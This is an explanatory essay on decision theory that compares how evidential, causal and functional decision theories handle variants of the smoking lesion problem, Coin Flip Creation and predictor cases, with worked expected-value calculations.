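In the usual story, the lesion makes people love smoking, and a smoker who notices that love already has evidence of having the lesion. But a lesion could instead change how people decide, without changing their desires. Everyone would then enjoy smoking equally and know the same facts. Carriers would tend to follow a rule that recommends smoking, such as causal decision theory, while other people would tend to follow one that recommends refraining, such as simple evidential decision theory. The gene in Yudkowsky's chewing-gum case works this way.

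Neal describes how such a world might come about. Long ago, everyone believed that smoking didn't cause cancer but that smokers got it more often, which was not yet true. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer, and some people smoked while others didn't. Later, researchers found that smokers did get cancer more often. When they randomly assigned people to smoke or not and made them comply, the two groups got cancer at the same rate. They also interviewed smokers and non-smokers and found no difference in what they believed or wanted. Everybody now knows all of this. Neal thinks the only explanation left is a common cause that gives people cancer and also inclines them, consciously or not, towards a decision rule that recommends smoking.

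The initial false belief helps explain where the correlation comes from, which Abram Demski found missing from the usual story. In Neal's story, people already have different decision rules, and the false belief is enough to make those rules lead to different choices. Carriers smoke and other people refrain, which makes the belief true. An evidential agent in this world has accurate statistics about smokers, unlike Eve in Yudkowsky and Soares's version.

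Neal admits that the story is rather implausible, though he thinks the ordinary smoking lesion is not much better.

### Could a lesion do this?

Ellery Eells thought the lesion could not change a rational person's decision rule. If it could, his tickle defence would fail. According to his 1982 book, a rational agent believes that whatever made her rational, such as her training or her genes, settles which rule she uses. He writes, in a passage that Khan quotes, that this influence "will be overwhelming". On this view, the lesion can still change what she believes and wants, but she would use the same rule with or without it.

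Neal replies that this works only if everyone involved is perfectly rational. They must all have worked out which decision theory is correct without making a mistake, which takes more than being sensible and trying hard. The long argument over Newcomb's problem suggests that people don't meet this standard, since many careful people take one box and many take two, and they can't all be right. Eells could answer that a theory of rational choice is only about people who make no such mistakes. Neal would then set the case aside, as he does with smokers who can sense their cravings.

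Arif Ahmed, who also defends EDT, objects instead that a realistic lesion would make people smoke more whether or not they had heard of it. Under both EDT and CDT, someone who enjoys smoking and doesn't know that it is a sign of anything should smoke, so a lesion that only turned her from an evidential agent into a causal one would not change what she did. If carriers who know nothing about the lesion also smoke more than other people, the lesion must affect them in some other way, presumably through their desires. Ahmed calls it "absurd" to suppose that the lesion works by promoting a decision rule.

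Neal accepts this reasoning for a population that includes uninformed people, but nobody in his story is uninformed. Even before the research, everyone believed there was a correlation that wasn't causal, so the two rules already gave different advice. Ahmed's argument therefore makes the case look unusual but doesn't show it is impossible.

Neal also finds the objection odd coming from Ahmed, who relies on a similar idea in discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that problem, two people choose separately whether to cooperate, and each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Ahmed imagines that one of them, Alice, thinks she and her partner share a "mechanism of deliberation". Even if she knows her beliefs and desires exactly, and which way she is leaning halfway through, she doesn't know where her reasoning will end until she decides. Her decision therefore gives her new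 evidence about her partner's.

Ahmed isn't contradicting himself, since Alice and her partner both know what problem they face, and the mechanism they share need not affect people who don't know. But if deliberation can provide evidence beyond what Alice's desires provide, then a lesion that affects deliberation can put a smoker in Alice's position.

### No craving to notice

Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, that 90% of carriers follow a rule that recommends smoking, and that 10% of everyone else does. A thousand people then divide like this:

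| | Lesion | No lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Refrains | 50 | 450 | 10% |

With the cancer rates of the original problem, EDT values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $892,000. The tickle defence can't change this ranking, because all thousand people have the craving and noticing it gives the agent no evidence about whether she has the lesion. She gets her first personal evidence about that when she decides, so EDT recommends refraining.

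She could, however, notice which rule she follows. Suppose she realises that she is an evidential agent and that only 10% of evidential agents have the lesion. If the lesion affects smoking only by affecting people's rules, her chance of having it is now 10% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth $893,000 and refraining $892,000, so under EDT she should smoke. Every evidential agent who knew this about herself would smoke too, and smoking would stop being a sign of the lesion. The story therefore works only if people can't tell which rule they follow, much as Demski's robots couldn't tell what they wanted.

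It is easier to believe that people don't know their own decision rule than that they don't know their own desires. Most people know whether they would like a cigarette, but few could say whether they choose by conditional probabilities or by causal effects, and most have never heard of the distinction. In Neal's story, everyone thinks that her own way of deciding is the rational one, so no one can use that belief to work out whether she has the lesion.

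The case also gives some reason to doubt Huttegger's claim that EDT and CDT conflict only when someone "expects not to be fully effective as an agent". Nothing prevents these people from acting on their reasoning. They may expect to carry out whatever they decide, and be unsure only of which rule they are using.

### Why Neal would still smoke

Neal compares the case to a more ordinary one, in which you notice that people who seem to you to make good decisions get cancer more often than people who seem to make bad ones. This would be surprising but explainable, since a gene might affect both thinking and cancer, or an early tumour might affect the brain. Neal wouldn't expect to avoid cancer by doing something he thought was irrational, and he thinks the same about smoking. If he decided to smoke, he would expect to get cancer, but he wouldn't count that as a reason to change his mind, because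 he knows that smoking doesn't cause it.

Non-smokers might taunt a dying smoker by asking why, if she is so smart, she is dying. Neal thinks she can answer, as in the usual problem, that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. He is less sure that she can tell the non-smokers they could have done better. In the usual problem, they gave up a pleasure for nothing. In this version, most of them lack the lesion and so, as the smoker sees it, the clear-headedness that comes with it. They could have reasoned better only by an unusual effort.

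Neal then asks how an evidential theorist can justify smoking when the lesion affects desire but refraining when it affects the decision rule. She can answer that she has already learned the bad news from her craving in the first case, but can learn it only from her act in the second. This is consistent, but it makes her decision depend on how the lesion gets people to smoke, although smoking is equally harmless and pleasant in both cases. People who share Neal's intuition will think her decision shouldn't depend on this. Neal concedes that these judgements are intuitive and that an advocate of EDT might not share them.

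### Would you pay to find out?

Neal adapts a further argument from the philosopher John Pollock. In Pollock's story, a gene explains why a predictor can tell who will take one box in Newcomb's problem, and a $500 test shows which variant a person has. Pollock thinks that anyone who had seen her result would take both boxes, whatever it was. He concludes that she should take both boxes without paying for the test.

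In Neal's version, the smoker can pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion, though the knowledge has no value to her in itself. A causal agent won't pay, because she will smoke whatever the result is. Neal expects an evidential agent to pay and then smoke regardless of the result. Once she knows whether she has the lesion, smoking is no longer evidence about it, so nothing outweighs the pleasure. He finds it clearly irrational to pay for a result that she knows won't affect what she does.

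Whether EDT really recommends paying depends on something Neal doesn't spell out, which is what paying would tell her about herself. Write w for her probability of having the lesion given that she pays, r for the same probability given that she refrains untested, and t for the price. With the usual payoffs,

V(pay, then smoke) − V(refrain) = $1,000 − t − $980,000 × (w − r)

If paying is just as good a sign as refraining, w equals r and she will pay anything up to $1,000. That equality is quite plausible, because causal agents don't buy the test, so buying it marks her as an evidential agent. But at Pollock's price of $500, she pays only if w exceeds r by less than about 0.05 percentage points. If she learned nothing about herself from paying, w would be 50% and r would be 10%, and she would turn down even a free test, because she would rather have the good news that comes with refraining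 than find out the truth.

So EDT gives odd advice in both cases, though Neal describes only one of them. Ahmed could give the same reply he gave Pollock. Before the test, the agent's act is a symptom of something she cares about, and afterwards it isn't, so she faces a different problem and may rightly solve it differently. Anyone who insists that this change can't matter unless her beliefs about causes also change is assuming that EDT is false.

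This is a fair reply to the claim that EDT contradicts itself, but it probably won't persuade someone who was undecided. An evidential agent who buys the test ends up smoking. Her health is the same as if she had smoked without buying it, but she has less money. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) keeps her money, as the causal agent does, provided that she would smoke after either result.

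### What functional decision theory recommends

Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model covers only a lesion that changes desires. The sums below extend their equation (4) to lesions that change decisions in other ways, and they don't appear in the 2017 paper. Everyone now gains $1,000 by smoking. As before, p is the agent's probability of having the lesion. Write H for the expected value of her health:

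H = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000

The lesion may have helped to determine which rule she follows, but no arrow runs from FDT's output to the lesion or to cancer, so H is the same whether she imagines FDT returning "smoke" or "refrain". (This assumes that the lesion favours certain rules and doesn't select them by checking what they would recommend.)

Suppose first that she knows she follows FDT, while the lesion steers other people towards CDT and away from EDT. FDT's output is certain to control what she does, so

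EU(smoke) = H + $1,000

EU(refrain) = H

Smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining. If FDT agents carry the lesion as often as other people do, p is 50%, and smoking is worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000. The lesion might also make people more likely to adopt FDT, since FDT is another rule that recommends smoking. If this raises p to 90%, smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000. Following FDT is then very bad news, but she has that news before she decides, and returning "refrain" would not improve her health.

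Now suppose that she doesn't know which of two rules she follows. One is FDT, and the lesion promotes it; the other is common among people without the lesion. Let c be her probability that FDT is the rule controlling her act, and q her probability that the other rule returns "smoke". If the other rule's output doesn't depend on FDT's, then

EU(smoke) = H + c × $1,000 + (1 − c) × q × $1,000

EU(refrain) = H + (1 − c) × q × $1,000

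Smoking is worth c × $1,000 more than not smoking. With p and c at 50% and q at 0, smoking is worth $500,500 and not smoking is worth $500,000. If c is 1%, the difference is $10. People who follow FDT are more likely to get cancer than people who follow the other rule, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because H already averages over both groups and changing FDT's output moves nobody from one group to the other.

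Someone can work through equation (4) without knowing that she follows FDT, because people can reason in a certain way without being able to name or describe it, as they do in Neal's story. If she does recognise her rule, c becomes 1 and the margin returns to $1,000. The other rule also has to recommend refraining, at least most of the time, or the correlation disappears. If carriers followed CDT and everyone else followed FDT, for example, everybody would smoke.

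A lesion might also leave her rule alone and sometimes override her decision. Let h be the probability that a carrier smokes whatever she has decided. Then

EU(smoke) = H + $1,000

EU(refrain) = H + p × h × $1,000

The last term is there because a carrier still enjoys the cigarette when the lesion overrides her decision. Deciding to smoke is worth (1 − p × h) × $1,000 more than deciding to abstain. If p is 50% and h is 20%, the difference is $900. If p is still 50% but the lesion always overrides carriers, it is $500. It reaches zero only if she is certain that she has the lesion and that it will override her, in which case her decision has no effect.

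| What the lesion does | Chance that FDT's output controls the act | Smoking wins by |
|---|---|---|
| Selects other people's rules; she knows that she follows FDT | 1 | $1,000 |
| Affects which of two rules she follows | c | $1,000 × c |
| Sometimes makes carriers smoke whatever they decide | 1 − p × h | $1,000 × (1 − p × h) |

The margin is always $1,000 times the chance that FDT's output controls her act, so it can be very small but never negative.

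A small margin leaves less room for a mistake about the graph. Suppose that returning "smoke" raised an agent's chance of cancer, and that cancer costs her $1,000,000. If her output were certain to control her act, an increase of one in a thousand would cancel the advantage of smoking. If the chance of control were 1%, an increase of one in 100,000 would be enough. So an agent who doubts that FDT has much influence on what she does needs to be very sure that cancer doesn't depend on its output.

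### Does an overridden agent still have a choice?

EDT does badly when the lesion can override decisions. Suppose p is still 50% and h is still 20%, and the agent expects to refrain unless the lesion makes her smoke. Only carriers would then smoke, so smoking would prove that she has the lesion, while refraining would lower her chance of having it to about 44%. Under EDT, smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining about $554,000, so she refrains, as she expected. The cosmic ray problem has the same structure, with a ray in place of the lesion.

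Ahmed's suggestion that her real choice is whether to *try* to smoke would help here, because only her decision is up to her, and that decision is no sign of the lesion. Eells and Elliott Sober argued instead, in 1986, that a rational agent should regard her own slips as random, so that they don't favour whichever act matches the state of the world. If she thought something would force her act to fit the correlation whatever she decided, she should not treat the situation as a decision problem.

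In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Brad Armendt agrees about the extreme case but points out that slips can favor one act without making it inevitable. He uses Bas van Fraassen's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two similar prisoners may fail to do what they have chosen, and one tends to slip when the other does. A prisoner's beliefs and desires don't cause the slips, so knowing them can't remove this correlation. The same is true of the lesion. With h at 20%, four carriers in five do what they decide, so it makes sense for an agent to ask what she should decide.

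Eells and Sober anticipated this objection. They argued that standards of rational choice apply less as slips become more lopsided, and that EDT goes wrong only to the extent that those standards don't apply. Armendt doubts that the standards apply by degrees. Even if they do, he says, EDT still fails in problems where they apply to a considerable degree.

A commenter on the online post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* raises a related worry. The commenter would smoke if the lesion had no effect on reasoning, but thinks the question is "ill defined" if it does, because some strategies may be unavailable or may succeed only some of the time. This is a good reason to ask for more detail, but once the problem states the chance that a decision will succeed, equation (4) can be applied, and the advice changes only if that chance is zero.

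### The case for refraining

Some participants in online debates think an agent should not smoke if the lesion affects which decision theory people use. One commenter distinguished three kinds of lesion. If the lesion changes only what people want, or makes only irrational people smoke more, the commenter thought a rational agent should smoke. But if it makes people more likely to adopt a theory that tells them to smoke, the commenter advised following EDT and not smoking. The reasoning seems to be that using such a theory is then a sign of having the lesion, so it is better not to use it.

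People who follow EDT in such a world are healthier on average. The advice is wrong to treat this as a reason to adopt EDT, because someone who adopted it to live longer would still have whatever lesion she was born with. Choosing a theory is another act that the lesion can influence. Evidential and causal agents will disagree about this choice as they do about smoking, since the evidential agent will want to choose the theory that healthy people have and the causal agent will see no point in doing so.

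Sjölander works out what a change of theory would do by imagining a policy-maker who sets the theory everyone follows. The ranking of CDT and EDT stays the same even if the lesion influences which theory each person follows, because the policy-maker's choice overrides that influence.

Suppose that 500 carriers follow CDT and smoke, and 500 other people follow EDT and refrain. The carriers average $11,000 and the others $990,000, so the overall average is $500,500. If the policy-maker converts the carriers to EDT and they stop smoking, the same number of people die and the overall average falls to $500,000. Converting everyone to CDT or FDT raises the average to $501,000.

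Another commenter would refrain from smoking and take one box because they considered the two problems the same. A contributor to the same debate defended this view with a new version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, the predictor first decides whether to give the agent the million, then hides a device in the box that influences her brain so that she takes one box if the money is there and both if it isn't. She feels as if she is deciding normally. The contributor thought this was exactly the smoking lesion problem.

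That is true under FDT too, but it doesn't follow that she should take one box. The predictor in this version never considers what she would decide, so the money doesn't depend on the output of her decision function. If there is any chance that the device will fail to control her, then by equation (4) she should take both boxes, for the same reason that she should smoke. The device makes her choice depend on what the predictor has already done, instead of the other way round. The correlation between her choice and the money can be as strong as in the original problem, so an evidential theorist may see no reason to treat the two problems differently.

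## What if the agent was made to choose one way?

A hidden device that sometimes fails leaves the agent some control over what she does. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Johannes Treutlein (2017) describes an agent who always makes the choice her maker intended. He calls the problem *Coin Flip Creation* and uses it to argue that evidential decision theory (EDT) is right about the smoking lesion too.

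Omega, a being that predicts perfectly and never lies, offers the agent the two boxes from Newcomb's problem. It tells her that it created her and tossed a coin on the day she was born. If the coin landed heads, Omega designed her to take only the opaque box in this problem, and it put $1,000,000 in that box. If the coin landed tails, Omega designed her to take both boxes, and it left the opaque box empty. She doesn't know how Omega did this. It may have given her a particular decision theory or added one fixed rule to an ordinary human brain.

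| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 (never happens) |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 (never happens) | $1,000 |

Under EDT, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, because taking one box proves that the coin landed heads. If people instead choose as Omega intended with probability g, whichever way the coin lands, EDT still favors one box whenever g is above 50.05%.

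A causal agent gives heads a 50% chance whatever she does, so she values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000. Treutlein expects the same answer from timeless decision theory and its relatives, which include functional decision theory (FDT). A coin doesn't run or model anyone's decision function, so how it landed doesn't depend on that function's output.

### The case for one box

In this problem, everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and everyone who takes both gets $1,000. EDT seems to win by the measure Yudkowsky and Soares favour, the utility that agents achieve.

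Treutlein sees no difference between how the coin leads to two-boxing and how the lesion leads to smoking. If he is right, someone who takes one box should also refrain from smoking, and FDT gives the wrong advice in both cases. He accepts that the tickle defence may apply, but he thinks that as long as the agent's act is still evidence about her health, she should use it.

*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (*Synthese*, 1987) made a similar comparison earlier. It argues that cases of genetically influenced choice match a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes sure she is right by interfering with the agent's decision, rather than the usual version. Unlike Treutlein, the article concludes that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, agree about these cases.

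In a second version of Treutlein's problem, Omega tosses the coin and creates the agent as before, but then simulates her decision and fills the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes one box. An FDT agent now takes one box, because the simulation runs her decision function. Yet the simulation's choice always matches the coin toss, so the same people get the same amounts of money in both versions. Treutlein finds it confusing that the best choice should change.

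A defender of FDT can answer that the money depends on the agent's decision in one version and on a coin in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares already draw this kind of distinction between predictors and lesions, so FDT is at least consistent. But Treutlein doubts that the difference should matter when the payoffs are the same, and restating the difference gives him no new reason to think it should.

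### Does the agent decide anything?

Many people object that the agent in this problem has no choice. Treutlein answers that physics determines everyone's choices, including those in the original Newcomb's problem. Even an agent who knew her entire source code would have to treat her decision as open until she made it.

A commenter on his essay raised a narrower objection. Suppose three gurus raise orphans, and one teaches causal decision theory, one teaches evidential decision theory, and one teaches a theory from FDT's family. Omega creates three heads children and three tails children, and gives each guru one of each. The evidential guru's pupils both try to take one box, but one mysteriously finds herself taking both. The causal guru's pupils both try to take two boxes, but one mysteriously takes only one and gets the million. Every guru ends up with one rich pupil and one poor one, so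 no theory deserves credit for the money.

Treutlein replied that Omega doesn't have to frustrate anyone. It could create the tails children so that they never find the evidential guru convincing, and they would then take both boxes willingly. He joked that the commenter's own resistance to EDT might be a sign of living in a tails world.

This removes the gap between what the children decide and what they do, but the coin then determines which theory each child accepts. Comparing rich one-boxers with poor two-boxers then means comparing people who were given full boxes with people who weren't. As with a lesion that promotes a decision rule, persuading everyone to take one box would lower the population's average payoff, and persuading everyone to take both would raise it. Treutlein could reply that nobody can persuade them because Omega has allowed for every influence, but then no theory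 can make any of them richer.

Another commenter defended FDT's choice of both boxes. After tails, Omega might make the agent follow FDT, and she would get only $1,000. She couldn't have done better by following EDT, because Omega would have made her a two-boxer anyway. After heads, she wouldn't be following FDT at all. The commenter therefore blamed the coin for her low payoff.

This is a good answer to the charge that FDT loses her the million, but a weaker argument for taking both boxes, because the commenter also calls her decision "completely redundant". If Omega overrides every contrary decision, FDT gives the same value to deciding on one box and deciding on two.

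### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), a close relative of FDT, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His agent is a program that has access to its own source code and must choose an output for the memories and sensory data it receives. AlephNeil gives a plainer account in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*. The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated from the probabilities she had before she observed anything. She allows for the possibility that others can inspect her strategy before she carries it out.

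AlephNeil thinks a UDT agent smokes. If a lesion makes people smoke without changing their utilities, it must have determined part of their program before they had any control over it. A UDT agent wants to "wipe the slate clean" and decide what program to write, so it disregards the correlation between the lesion and the decision. One commenter said that this way of reaching the correct answer "seems like cheating".

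Treutlein objects that rewriting one's own program is also a physical event with causes. The coin may have determined how the agent would rewrite herself. If she ignores the coin and takes both boxes, she still finds the opaque box empty.

However, a commenter who had spent years formalizing UDT in logic thought that a selfish UDT agent would take one box. In this version of the theory, the agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". She can prove that statement from the description of Coin Flip Creation without first proving that the money is there. The commenter thought an altruistic agent would be indifferent. Treutlein reached the same conclusion by imagining a quantum coin that lands heads in half of all worlds and tails in the rest, so that half of the people Omega creates get the million whatever the agent does.

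Treutlein asked whether a similar proof was possible in the smoking lesion problem. The commenter would not give a clear answer until someone restated the problem with Omega in it and said whether the agent was selfish. Treutlein guessed that a fully specified smoking lesion would no longer count against EDT.

The answer depends on what the agent may assume in her proof. In the simplest evidential model, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. If she treats this as a law that holds whatever she decides, she can prove that if she refrains, she doesn't have the lesion, so she refrains. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model, the correlation results from FDT's output, so she can't use it as a premise when she decides.

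### Deciding which world to inhabit

Vladimir Nesov, who also replied to Treutlein, noticed that the coin toss limits which agents Omega can create. After tails, Omega needs someone who will take both boxes, so if the agent's reasoning leads her to take one, Omega has to create a different agent. By deciding to take one box, she therefore settles that she exists only if the coin landed heads.

Nesov thinks this makes taking one box slightly better, because the agent in the other world will follow a different and possibly crazier decision theory and may be worse at putting money to good use. If the agent making the choice is altruistic and expects her counterpart to spend the money just as well, her choice doesn't matter. If Omega tells her how the coin landed, she should choose as Omega intended, because she can then exist in both worlds.

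Treutlein asked Nesov whether the same reasoning applies to smoking, since a UDT agent who refrains might become more likely to exist in a world where she has no lesion. Nesov's answer didn't address this, but the values are easy to calculate. Suppose a maker tosses a coin for each person, gives the lesion only to people who will smoke, and omits it only from people who will refrain. Everyone enjoys smoking, and the cancer rates are the usual ones. The table gives the value of each option in both problems, depending on what the agent's output changes and whose payoff she counts.

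| Her output changes | She counts | One box / both boxes | Refrain / smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her act | Her own payoff | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| The world she exists in | The payoff of whoever exists | $500,500 / $500,500 | $500,500 / $500,500 |
| The world she exists in | Her own payoff where she exists | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |

A selfish FDT agent would refrain from smoking in the bottom row. But the bottom two rows require someone to match people to lesions based on what they would decide, and nobody does this when the lesion is inherited. The top row applies to the ordinary smoker, so she smokes.

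Treutlein expected the argument to carry over because he thought no study could find a correlation between UDT agents' genes and their smoking unless refraining made such an agent less likely to have the lesion. The formal model is a counterexample, because differing desires produce the correlation there without preventing anyone from existing.

The bottom row is also a doubtful account of what a selfish agent should want. The agent in that row leaves the world where she doesn't exist out of her sum, although someone else is there with an empty box. And if Omega only adds one rule to an ordinary brain, the same person would plausibly exist after either toss. She would then have a stake in both worlds, and the middle row would describe her better.

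Wei Dai had made a similar distinction about an earlier puzzle, from Caspar Oesterheld's *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. Omega looks at the agent's DNA and leaves the opaque box empty if she has a gene that most two-boxers have. Dai thought the right choice depended on how Omega had picked the gene. If it picked one at random that happened to be correlated with two-boxing, then UDT agents can't change how many boxes are full, and they should take both. If it looked for the most common gene among two-boxers, their own decision might make their gene the one it picked, so they might do better to take one box. Dai thought the chewing-gum case was like the random pick, because nothing searches for genes correlated with chewing gum and then gives their carriers abscesses.

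Oesterheld objected that the body always reads the harmful gene, whereas Dai's Omega would mostly look at irrelevant ones. But a gene can do harm every time without anyone having chosen it for its effect on decisions. Treutlein used a coin to avoid this dispute, but this doesn't quite work, because Omega still has to find an agent to fit each toss. If Omega checks what the agent would decide, her decision affects where she exists.

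Treutlein suspected that Nesov's reasoning, if applied everywhere, would turn UDT into a form of EDT. He mentioned a case by Nate Soares in which gamma rays play much the same role as the ray in the cosmic ray problem. A UDT agent might avoid the better box there because agents who take it exist only where the rays strike. Treutlein would welcome UDT becoming a form of EDT, since EDT seems easier to formalise. FDT, however, would lose one of its clearest advantages over EDT, so its defenders have good reason to limit the argument to cases where something actually selects agents by their decisions.

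### A game with two genes

In *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a writer called pallas argues for EDT with a game that looks more like the smoking lesion. The agent must press button A or button B. People with one gene have a life expectancy of 100 years, while people with another die of cancer at 40 on average. Omega, which is always right, predicts that everyone who presses A has the long-life gene and everyone who presses B has the other. Pallas would press A and expects people to pay a lot of money to do so. If pressing either button indicated the matching gene with only 90% probability, people who pressed A would live 94 years on average and people who pressed B would live 46, a gap of 48 years instead of 60.

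The buttons themselves are free and harmless, so an FDT agent who thinks her genes don't depend on her choice has nothing against pressing A. She disagrees with pallas only if A costs something. One commenter listed three ways in which Omega could always be right:

- It lets people play only if their choice will match their genes.
- It makes people press the button that matches their genes, whatever they intended.
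- It changes people's genes to match the button they will press.

The commenter thought people had a reason to commit to A only if Omega changed their genes. FDT implies the same if A costs money. Suppose Omega chooses players from 1,000 people, half with each gene. If they would all pay for A, Omega invites the 500 with the long-life gene, and they all pay. If they would all press B, it invites the other 500, and nobody pays. The same 500 people have the long-life gene either way, so paying doesn't give anyone that gene, just as paying the predictor in XOR blackmail doesn't get rid of termites. Someone Omega doesn't invite still exists and has the same genes, so Nesov's argument gives her no reason to pay. But if Omega changes genes to match its forecast, pressing A is worth 60 years of life, and an FDT agent pays.

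Pallas thinks the mechanism is irrelevant as long as the forecast is reliable, and uses Newcomb's Soda to show how much money ignoring it would lose. Suppose the soda matches the ice cream 99.9999% of the time. By pallas's count, someone who ate chocolate a million times would win nearly $1 trillion, and someone who ate vanilla about $1 billion. But the trial assigns the sodas at random. Anyone who stuck to vanilla for a million rounds would get the chocolate soda in about half of them and win about $501 billion, compared with $500 billion for sticking to chocolate. Pallas's figures describe people whose choices follow the soda, not people with a fixed policy.

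Another commenter described a country where rich people tend to speak in a distinctive way because of a "HavingRichParents gene", and asked whether someone could acquire the gene by learning to speak that way. Pallas agreed that the training would be foolish unless the correlation also held for people in the learner's position. The same condition applies to the chewing-gum case. Pallas thinks even an evidential reasoner should chew if the people in the study knew nothing about the link between the gene and gum. The reasoner should avoid gum only if those people knew what she knows and the correlation still held.

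## Who decides whether cancer depends on the agent's decision?

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) can't tell whether to pay for button A until she knows how Omega makes buttons and genes match. The smoking lesion problem raises the same issue. She smokes because her graph has no arrow from the output of her decision function to cancer. If it had one, she might do the same kind of calculation and refrain. Critics object that the verdict therefore depends on whether the arrow is included, and that FDT has no procedure for deciding where the arrows go.

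Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede this. Equation (4), their rule for choosing an act, takes the graph as an input. They think this rule is less well founded than the causal one, because Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and they aren't sure that it can be solved within Pearl's framework.

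Statistics alone can't show whether cancer depends on the agent's decision. In one hypothetical case, every carrier of the lesion smokes, nobody else does, and the lesion itself is harmless. Carriers get cancer because a doctor examines everyone at birth and gives carriers a slow tumour. In one version, she hates the lesion and doesn't care who smokes. In another, she hates smokers, has worked out that carriers will decide to smoke, and uses the lesion to find them. The same people fall ill in both versions, so their medical records would look the same. But if FDT returned "refrain" for people with the smoker's desires, the second doctor would have no reason to harm carriers. An FDT agent should therefore smoke in the first version and refrain in the second.

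A contributor to an online debate described a similar case, in which a predictor puts a cancer lesion into the DNA of anyone it expects to smoke. An FDT agent with that lesion should not smoke, even if the lesion is physically identical to an inherited one, so she has to know how the lesion got there as well as its biology.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

Schwarz thinks there is an earlier problem with the hypotheticals themselves. He knows of no good model for supposing something mathematically impossible, such as that FDT returns "refrain" when it actually returns "smoke". He worries that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and he has two other worries.

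One problem is that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. An agent who supposes that FDT returns "refrain" presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which together with the definition of FDT entails that FDT returns "smoke". She is then certain of the premises but gives no credence to what they entail, which violates the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is covered by a theorem of James Joyce, which shows that maximising expected utility follows from more basic constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

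This is only a limited problem for the smoker's calculation, which uses just her chance of having the lesion, two cancer rates and the value of a cigarette. These numbers are consistent with one another. The contradiction appears only if she traces the supposition's implications back through the arithmetic of her decision function. She can stop before then, but to know where to stop she needs some view of what the supposition affects.

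Schwarz's other worry is that the output of a function has no date or place. Philosophers understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event went differently, but it is less clear what else to change when supposing that a function has a different output. If FDT returned something else in one problem, it might also return something else in others. Schwarz points out that FDT could then recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

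In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model, this becomes a question about FDT(S), the output for someone with the smoker's desires, and FDT(R), the output for someone without them. Their graph has no arrow between the two. Even if both outputs changed together, the agent with the lesion would still smoke, because neither output affects cancer.

Supposing that FDT recommends something different might also mean supposing that other people acted differently. In Schwarz's case *Procreation*, someone knows that having children would make her life miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she might well never have been born, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells her to have children. A commenter replied that her father can't have faced the same choice, since his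 own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the daughter needs only some reason to believe that he did, and asked for a proper application of FDT instead of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement".

The smoker's lesion is inherited, so her parents' choices could matter too. Suppose they belonged to a generation of FDT agents in which carriers smoked and smokers tended to marry each other. If FDT had returned "refrain", fewer carriers would have met through smoking, and fewer children might have inherited the lesion from both sides. (The smoker herself might not have been born, which brings back Schwarz's puzzle.) Each percentage point off her chance of having the lesion would be worth $9,800 to her, nearly ten times the pleasure of smoking. The usual story doesn't mention marriage, and readers sensibly assume that it has no such effect, but they have to add that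 assumption themselves because it isn't in equation (4).

Schwarz also asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The smoker could suppose that she is the kind of agent who refrains in this problem, which is false but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, that an agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because, in Newcomb's problem, she would also have to imagine the predictor forecasting the new function's choice, so she would still need to know what else would change with the function.

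Schwarz's version has the same limitation. If the smoker imagines changing only her own disposition, she keeps her lesion. If she asks what would have made her a refrainer, she may conclude that she would have been born without the lesion. His proposal removes the impossibility, but she still has to decide what else to change in the case she imagines.

### Predictors who ask where you are from

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that a predictor needn't contain anything like the agent's algorithm. For example, it might base its predictions on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. MacAskill concludes that FDT does not recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing is supposed to be a main reason for adopting FDT.

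The reason the two nations differ determines whether this prediction depends on the agent's output. If Scots take one box because of their upbringing, and would do so whatever FDT returned, then nationality works like a lesion and an FDT agent should take both boxes. But if they take one box because many of them follow FDT, the prediction depends partly on FDT's output.

The sums for this second case are easy if the predictor uses a rule that Neal describes. She first tries the problem out on a sample of people, then fills everyone's opaque box if most of the sample took one box. Let her apply this rule to each nation separately, and let 90% of Scots and 10% of English people follow FDT while everyone else takes both boxes. An FDT agent who knows this can expect the following payoffs:

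| | FDT returns "one box" for her nation | FDT returns "both boxes" for her nation |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| English agent | $0 | $1,000 |

FDT agents are a large majority of Scots, so their output determines what the sample does and whether their opaque boxes are full. English FDT agents are too few to change their nation's majority, so their opaque boxes are empty whatever they choose. An FDT agent should therefore take one box if she is Scottish and both if she is English, while a causal agent takes both in either country.

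So MacAskill is right that FDT agents take both boxes from many predictors. One reply to him accepts this and distinguishes problems in which a choice is only evidence about the prediction from problems in which the prediction depends on the agent's function. On this view, FDT's supporters never wanted to take one box in every problem of the first kind. That is consistent, but it means they can't say without qualification that FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

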